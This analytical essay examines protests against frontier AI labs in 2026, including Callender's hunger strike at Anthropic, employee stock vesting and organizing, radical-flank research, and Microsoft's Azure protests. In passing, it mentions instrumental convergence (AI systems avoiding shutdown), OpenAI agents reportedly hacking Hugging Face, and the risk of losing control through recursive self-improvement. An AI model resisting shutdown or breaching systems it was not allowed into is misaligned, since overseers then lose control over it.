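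An employee who is thinking of resigning mainly needs to know how much of her stock has vested. Technology companies usually grant shares that employees earn over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the shares that haven't vested. New listings usually come with a lock-up, a period of up to about six months in which insiders cannot sell. The lock-up is a weak reason to stay, because it normally applies to people who have left as well.

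Suppose an engineer receives 9,600 shares, which vest at 200 a month over four years, with nothing paid out in the first six months. The six-month wait matches what Coxon said about Anthropic, but the other numbers are invented. At the first day's closing price, and before tax, quitting would have these effects:

| Time at the company | Value of shares kept | Value of shares given up |
|---|---|---|
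| 3 months | $0 | $932,832 |
| 2 years | $466,416 | $466,416 |
| 3½ years | $816,228 | $116,604 |

The newest engineer has the most stock to lose by quitting. The longest-serving engineer could live for years on the stock she keeps, once she can sell it. Engineers in between earn $19,434 in stock on top of salary for each extra month they work, so they always have a reason to wait a little longer. Companies often give additional grants to people they want to keep, which would make leaving more expensive for the longest-serving engineers too.

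The fall in the share price between the opening and the close reduced the value of the two-year engineer's unvested stock by about $69,000, and the savings she could leave with by the same amount.

The listing may therefore have made resignation easier for the people most likely to consider it. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had said in September that more senior employees tended to be more concerned about the danger, and they have probably had longer to earn stock. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei was worried in August that new hires weren't there for the company's mission. The headline is unfair to him. Any new hires who came for the money would have the strongest reason to stay until their stock vested.

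Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Some early employees could presumably have afforded to leave before the listing, and stayed because they thought their work was important. The temptation to stay for the money also predates the listing. Three weeks before it, Vendrov (2026) wrote in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* about the "fear-greed complex" that had paralyzed him at Anthropic three years earlier, and that he thought had since spread throughout the Bay Area.

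On the day of the listing, Nate Soares asked in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you might do it more safely than a competitor, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. He wasn't sure about either question, but he was confident that anyone who takes on the job must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He was addressing the company's leaders. By the same argument, an engineer could stay at the company, but she couldn't just keep quiet until her shares vest.

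If several employees leave in 2027, they may go soon after they can sell their shares, whether or not protesters are outside the building that week.

### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Four days after the listing, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He had demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before. His daily updates began on November 23, and a second protester, Sky Parker, soon joined him for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several other people sat with him around a table set with empty plates.

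Reichstadter had fasted at Anthropic in 2025 to get the company to stop work or its chief executive to meet him. Callender gave himself many more ways to finish. According to TechSpot, he would stop if any one of eight things happened:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
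3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition.
6. Someone comes up with a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
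7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set.

Anthropic could meet the first two demands by itself, but only the first is remotely likely. The company expected to raise about $104.8 billion from the listing and a related private stock sale. Eighty percent of that alone would be about $84 billion, which Anthropic would have to spend on lobbying just after it stopped developing its product.

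The warning Callender demanded would explain instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals. It would also state how long researchers have discussed human extinction and describe the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had already told investors that AI could be catastrophic, so Callender was largely asking it to tell its customers too.

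Employees could act on this without quitting. A product designer or a lawyer at Anthropic could propose a warning, even a much milder one, and argue that customers deserve the same candor as shareholders. The company would have the power to grant it, as Google did with the limits its staff sought on military work. But Callender put the demand to the company and didn't ask employees to campaign for it.

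The list also reduces the pressure on Anthropic. Callender will end the fast if his health gets bad enough, so managers can expect it to end whether or not they act. Still, that condition is much better for him than a threat to starve, and he was probably right to include it. The conditions about decision theory and collapsing infrastructure are harder to justify, since they make the protest more difficult to explain to a passerby.

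### Why recursive self-improvement

Callender's central demand is that Anthropic "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). One sign at his protest spelled out the initials as "Really Stupid Idea." In June, Anthropic said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at choosing which experiments to run. It acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control.

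This focus lets an employee refuse something more specific than "AI." A researcher whose project is to automate research could ask for a transfer. But that work is hard to separate from other work at a company where Claude writes most of the new code, because someone who improves Claude's coding ability for customers also improves the tool used to build the next model.

Recursive self-improvement could also weaken employees' bargaining power. If models take over choosing experiments as well as running them, managers will have less reason to care who resigns. Activists who hope researchers will refuse work therefore have a good reason to ask them soon.

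### What staff and the company are reported to have said

Callender claims that he talked with several Anthropic employees during the strike and that they were sympathetic. He also described people he believed to be connected with the venture capital firm a16z as sympathetic. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article, relays another website's account of what he said. The report is several steps removed from Callender, and it doesn't name the employees or describe anything they did.

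The story seems to have changed as outlets retold it. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days. In the Ukrainian article, he doesn't want to go past 40 days because he would like to spare the company bad publicity. That article also says he will move on to OpenAI if Anthropic refuses the warning, while TechSpot says he will do so if Anthropic agrees.

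Even if the account of the employees is accurate, "sympathetic" could mean that they agreed with a ban or that they felt sorry for a young man on hunger strike in late November. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

In a New York Times essay quoted by Tadepalli, Jasmine Sun writes that some anxious employees had begun asking whether Anthropic should stop training better frontier models even if competitors might not. According to Sun, Amodei rejected the idea and "urged staff members to stop listening to outside activists." He said the company could pace itself without hurting its position.

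If Sun's account is right, some employees were considering having Anthropic stop alone, which goes further than a conditional pause. Amodei also seems to have believed that activists were influencing them. He may have been wrong, and "outside activists" could equally describe researchers and bloggers whom the staff read, rather than protesters. The essay appeared on November 18, before both the rally and Callender's fast, so neither can have prompted his remark.

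On December 2, Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). If he continues, his fortieth day will be January 1, 2027.

### The dispute over civil disobedience

Pho describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Transformer describes the movement's traditional approach as an "inside game" by people working at labs, in government and at think tanks. It also cites a report by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, which found most of this advocacy slow and "disconnected from broader public energy."

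*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that campaigners turn from demonstrations to direct action, such as sit-ins and blockades, when researchers' warnings are ignored while powerful interests profit from the technology. The essay's model is Ende Gelände, a German climate movement known for blocking coal mines.

By November 2026, the frontier labs' response to the danger of AI was more confusing than indifference. Amodei had called for a slower pace, more than a thousand lab employees had signed a letter about it, and Anthropic had included the danger in its prospectus. A supporter of civil disobedience can say that agreement without action is worse than indifference, because it makes everyone feel that someone is handling the problem. An opponent can say that persuasion is plainly working and that this would be a bad time to start blocking doors.

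Opponents also worry about activists deciding alone whether to act. Suppose a blockade would do more harm than good, perhaps by turning engineers against safety work, and 20 activists consider it independently. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is a good idea, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The usual remedy is to consult others and give weight to their doubts before acting.

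The calculation assumes that the blockade is harmful, which is disputed. It also ignores that activists talk to each other and need others to help them block a door. But it helps explain why some safety advocates are wary of tactics that a handful of people can adopt without anyone else's agreement. The same reasoning could apply to the labs, since a few people can also found an AI company over the objections of people who think it is too dangerous.

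Hunger strikes also draw the objection that praise for one striker may encourage others to harm themselves. Some advocates want people to work out very carefully how a fast would change anything before they risk their health. Others reply that their colleagues dismiss hunger strikes too quickly, without good evidence that the strikes fail. The evidence that large nonviolent protests can work is better, but it doesn't easily apply to one man fasting outside an office.

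## Does outside pressure help or hinder organizing from inside?

Eight episodes at frontier labs, and one at Microsoft for comparison, offer some evidence. The departures in the table happened around the time of the protests, for reasons the protesters largely shared. None of the people who left the labs is known to have named a protest as the cause.

| Case | Request | Tactic and numbers | Staff response | Company response | Departures | Inside organizing before and after |
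|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 | Drop military clients; quit | Lawful picket, dozens | Unknown | No known reply | None known | None known |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | Shut down; permanent ban | Blocked doors, a handful of people | Unknown | Called the police | None known | None known |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 | Publish safety reports on time | Lawful protest, about 60 | Some looked bemused | Said it was keeping its promises | None known | Union drive over weapons had begun; none known over safety reports |
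| Anthropic and DeepMind, September 2025 | Stop work; promise a conditional pause | Hunger strikes, three men | Some sympathy, second-hand | No direct answer | None known | None known as a result |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, March 2026 | Drop the deal; quit | Chalk, then a protest by about three dozen | Looked away outside; some criticized the deal publicly | Amended the contract the night before the protest | Caitlin Kalinowski | Joint letter with Google staff came first |
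| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse the deal or limit it | Petition (about 250), letter (more than 600), union bid | Employees led it | Signed the deal | Alexander Turner, René Mayrhofer, Sofia Liguori | Union drive came first; unions applied for recognition in November |
| Marches in London and San Francisco, 2026 | Promise or impose a pause | Lawful marches, from two dozen people to about 300 | Few identifiable employees | No known reply | None known | Employees' letter in July, 17 days after a march |
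| Anthropic, November 2026 | Ban recursive self-improvement | Rally of more than 100, sit-in by five, hunger strike | Some sympathy, second-hand | No known answer | None known | Some staff were already discussing a pause; too early to judge the effect |
| Microsoft, 2024–26 | Cut ties with the Israeli military | Conference protests, encampment, office sit-in | Some took part | Fired at least four; cut some services to one unit | A technician in Italy | Workers' campaign came first and continued |

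Staff organized most openly in the military disputes, and there employees started before the protesters arrived. Where outsiders started alone, as at OpenAI in 2024, no one has reported any employee organizing that followed. The July letter might be an exception, but its signers didn't credit the marches. The lack of reports is weak evidence, though, because outsiders wouldn't see a petition that stayed inside a company.

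Employees mostly organized in response to news. In explaining why they acted, they cited the Pentagon's deadline, the killings in Minneapolis and the attack on Hugging Face. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab's essay in Waging Nonviolence about its research, argues that such trigger events amplify existing movements more than they create new ones. That is a reason to have a protest group ready before such an event. At the labs, however, the people best placed to respond were employees who already had colleagues, chat channels and access to management.

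The outsiders who helped employees most gave them something they could use. Protect Democracy organized a legal brief for them to sign, and the unions gave them a procedure for seeking recognition. Protesters outside company offices usually offer only an argument that many employees have already heard.

### How pressure could help

A protest can give colleagues an excuse to raise a subject that might otherwise seem strange to bring up at work. Anthropic staff had little need of one, since according to Jacob Coxon they were already discussing the big risks every week. Dario Amodei reportedly advised ignoring outside activists, which suggests that the activists' ideas were reaching staff, though not necessarily through protests.

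Protesters could have been more useful at Google, where a DeepMind researcher thought many colleagues had never heard of the Pentagon contract. Some of them would have learned about it from a flyer at King's Cross listing its terms, but not from the slogan "Quit your job!"

Outside pressure can also make it harder for managers to ignore their staff. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies. OpenAI's contract fits that argument fairly well, since the company amended it while users were deleting the app and employees were complaining. A few dozen protesters don't threaten revenue, but they can attract reporters. *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with the campaign against genetically modified crops, finds that small AI protests have received outsized media coverage.

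Media coverage of a protest doesn't necessarily harm the company. On the day of the rally at Anthropic, the company's shares opened about a third above their offering price. PauseAI's complaint about Google's safety reports is more likely to have succeeded, but if it did, it worked through Parliament rather than through DeepMind's staff.

Protests may help people who leave by giving them an audience. Daniel Kokotajlo addressed a crowd at Anthropic, but he and Coxon were already well known and probably brought the protesters more attention than they received in return. A less famous engineer might gain more from a rally, but even then a reporter could be more useful, as Liguori's success in publicizing DeepMind's non-disparagement clause suggests.

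### Research on radical flanks

An engineer circulating a petition may look more sensible next to a protester chaining a door shut. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme wing increases support for its moderate wing. The effect can also be negative if people start to see the moderates as extremists too.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, which earlier studies had not done.

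The first experiment was about animal rights. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and doused delivery trucks with blood. Some advocated violence. The second experiment was about the climate. Its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

Radical tactics made people like the radicals less and the moderates slightly more. In the first experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 with radical tactics and 5.01 without them. In the second, which used a different scale, it was 73.15 with them and 69.31 without. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations. If support follows a bell curve, there is about a 54% chance that a random person who had read about the radicals would support the moderates more than a random person who had not.

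Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates. If the same is true of AI protests, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI look reasonable, but its blockades might.

Simpson and his coauthors warn that their design favored a positive result because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They also expect the benefit to shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade people that the groups are closely aligned. PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse, so opponents could do this with little effort.

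Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support* examines the effect outside an experiment. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people beforehand and 1,415 of them again afterward. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more also tended to show larger increases in identification with Friends of the Earth (regression estimate 0.14, p = 0.004) and support for it (0.09, p = 0.007). Both associations were statistically significant.

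COP27, a United Nations climate summit, overlapped with the blockade and could explain some of the change. The researchers reply that if the summit were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil would be linked to support for climate policies as well as for Friends of the Earth, but they found a link only to support for Friends of the Earth. This makes the summit a less likely explanation, but people who followed climate news closely during those two weeks could still have learned more about both groups. The team later published the work as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

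Other experiments suggest that blocking doors may reduce support for a movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 French participants, compared a peaceful march with occupying an office building, blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. Support for moderate groups did not increase. In six earlier experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Two of the researchers behind those experiments also worked on the 2022 study.

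But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, which found that disruption could alienate people from the activists without reducing support for the cause. Vandeweerdt's preliminary British results, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, are even more favorable. Participants in that study saw real news articles about disruptive protests, which may be closer to how the public usually encounters them.

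Studies find fairly consistently that radical tactics make radicals unpopular. Whether moderates benefit seems to depend on the movement and the study's design, and any benefit is small.

### Employees are a different audience

These studies measured the attitudes of the public, not of employees at the targeted companies. Participants in the 2022 study read about people throwing stones at employees' cars, but the employees in those cars might have answered differently.

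Even a small effect could matter inside a lab. Suppose 300 of 3,000 employees would sign a petition, and willingness to sign follows a bell curve. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations toward signing would add about 80 signatures, and an equal shift away from signing would lose nearly 70. The 0.14 figure is the size of the effect on the public, and nobody knows which direction the effect would go among employees.

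*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found mixed effects in two experiments, one about a university's catering (485 participants) and one about fracking (455 participants). A radical flank increased support for moderates in the catering experiment. In the fracking experiment, it reduced support for the radicals without increasing support for moderates, and people who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. Employees who worry about AI might therefore react more strongly than their colleagues to a blockade, either favorably or unfavorably.

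The Just Stop Oil survey also found hints of polarization. As people became more aware of the protests, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more supportive of climate policies and skeptics less supportive, though this pattern could have been due to chance. If something similar happened at a lab, a petition could gain both signers and opponents.

The July letter is the best case for outside pressure helping lab staff. Employees who wanted tools for pacing AI looked moderate compared with marchers demanding a pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. Some signers stressed that they didn't want to stop, and Simpson and his coauthors think this kind of distancing could strengthen the contrast. But both companies had their own reasons to endorse the letter, and there is no evidence that executives compared it with the marches.

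### Social Change Lab's work on AI

Social Change Lab has also studied what makes people willing to act on AI. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on the question. It planned to have people read about different harms, then measure what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a tech founder who is new to AI safety, describes a randomized trial run in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index ranks the harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that only 14%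 of people would act on extinction. The post also cites *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025), which identified psychological barriers to acting on warnings of extinction.

Protests about water and electricity use might draw bigger crowds, but they could be worse at persuading staff. An AI researcher can do little about either at work. The employees who explained why they had signed the July letter wrote about alignment and the speed of progress, and someone who fears losing control of AI may not recognize that concern in a crowd protesting data centers.

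The two audiences' concerns may overlap most on military uses of AI. Transformer reported in early 2026 that, in other research by Social Change Lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. At the time, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI were signing a letter about these weapons. People who see a threat aren't necessarily ready to act on it, but a protest about weapons would at least give employees and passersby a shared topic.

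Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's 2025 report on the AI safety movement, told Transformer that a radical flank can raise a subject's profile so that "all boats rise," or can tarnish the whole movement, particularly through violence. Her example of the positive effect was Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The group was unpopular and declared that its direct action had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, which benefited more moderate campaigners. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home is a likely example of the negative effect, though no one has shown that PauseAI or Stop AI was involved.

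### How pressure could hinder

People who feel attacked often defend their group, including colleagues they would normally criticize. The London marchers who told "techbros" to get back in the basement probably won over few engineers. But staff have shown less of this defensiveness than one might expect. In July, three months after the firebombing, more than a thousand employees joined their executives in signing the letter about pacing AI. The attack may still have discouraged employees from riskier action, such as organizing a joint refusal to work.

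Managers might also treat employees who dissent as allies of hostile outsiders. Even organizations that share the protesters' fears have worried about being associated with such outsiders. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman to run public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording. An AI lab would presumably be no more forgiving of an employee who appeared to support arson.

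There is no documented case of a lab punishing someone for talking to protesters, and open critics of the military deals, such as Andreas Kirsch and Aidan McLaughlin, apparently kept their jobs. But employees who expect trouble may avoid protesters, which could also explain why there are no documented cases.

The last danger is that a protest persuades people to quit. The employees most likely to do so are the most worried, and they are also the most likely to organize. Turner, for example, gathered signatures at Google for both the petition and the legal brief. If he had resigned in January, before the Pentagon dispute, someone else might have gathered them, but it's not obvious who.

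Protest resignations can cost a union a recognition ballot by removing its supporters. If 620 of DeepMind's roughly 1,200 eligible employees supported recognition and everyone voted, the union would win with about 52%. If 50 of those supporters resigned before the ballot, it would have 570 votes out of 1,150, just under half, and lose. The real level of support is unknown. The departures of Turner and Liguori did not stop the union drive, and an application for recognition followed weeks after Liguori left.

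This makes "Quit your job!" an awkward slogan for anyone who also hopes employees will organize. The chalked message "You must speak up" avoids this problem. A threat to resign can also help organizers, as Turner thought, but only while the people making it still work at the company.

### No Azure for Apartheid at Microsoft

At Microsoft, employees and outsiders protested together. No Azure for Apartheid, a workers' campaign named after the company's cloud computing service, wants Microsoft to cut ties with the Israeli military because of the war in Gaza.

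In 2025, Microsoft twice reviewed media reports that the Israeli military was using its technology to target civilians. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that employees and the public had raised concerns about these reports. It said that its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that its products had harmed anyone in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

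On August 6, The Guardian reported that the military was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. Nine days later the company announced a second review, led by a law firm, because the new allegations were "additional and precise."

Less than a week after that announcement, dozens of current and former employees occupied part of the headquarters campus in Redmond, Washington, according to *USA: Protest at Microsoft HQ* (Buncombe, 2025). Community activists helped set up the encampment, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). On August 26, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and livestreamed it. LeadDev reports that the company locked down the building and police arrested seven people. Only two of them,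 Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, still worked at Microsoft. CTech describes the other five as former employees and outside activists.

Microsoft fired Hattle and Fameli, who learned of it by voicemail. It also fired Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, who had taken part in the encampments, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. The company cited serious breaches of its policies and called the sit-in a "break-in." It also said the demonstrations had created "significant safety concerns," according to Dawn. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access* reports that about a dozen employees were fired or arrested over the protests.

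The firings show that employees can lose their jobs by joining a disruptive protest, but the outsiders' presence may not have affected the outcome much. A company would probably fire two engineers for occupying its president's office even if they had come alone. The outsiders did make it easier for Microsoft to call the sit-in a break-in, because not everyone there had a badge. The fired employees could keep protesting, but they could no longer raise the subject at team meetings.

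On September 25, a month after the sit-in, Smith told employees that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit within Israel's defense ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. He thanked the newspaper and didn't mention the protests, though he acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject and noted that he had discussed it at a recent staff meeting.

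Press coverage seems to have done more than the protests to cause this decision. Staff had been protesting for more than a year, and the first review, which followed their concerns, cleared the company. The second review began before the encampment and the sit-in, after The Guardian described a use of Azure that broke a specific rule. According to Smith, the newspaper also had sources with information that Microsoft could not get for itself, because it does not look at customers' content. Protesters could call for an investigation, but they could not supply that information.

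Smith had a reason not to credit people who had occupied his office, so his silence proves little. The campaign had kept attention on the issue inside the company, and managers who expected more protests had a reason to finish the review quickly. Smith also wrote that The Guardian's reports relied only "in part" on sources outside Microsoft, so employees may have helped. If so, those who secretly talked to a reporter may have been the most effective.

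The campaign's gains were limited. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology*. A year after the encampment, organizers were still asking Microsoft to cut its ties with the military.

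In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its work with security agencies around the world and new channels for staff to report concerns (Adelson, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, 2026). Employees could use these channels without risking arrest. Both changes followed from the internal review, so the press deserves some of the credit too. That month the campaign protested at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, for the third year in a row (The Arab Daily News, *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID*, 2026).

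A few weeks later, a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. ynet reports that he told colleagues they had "the power and the responsibility" to act because they built the technology, and urged them to join a "worker intifada." Signs at the Redmond encampment had used the same phrase. He may have decided to leave without the help of the campaign, which his coworkers had started, but he adopted its language. No one who left a frontier lab is known to have adopted a protest group's slogan.
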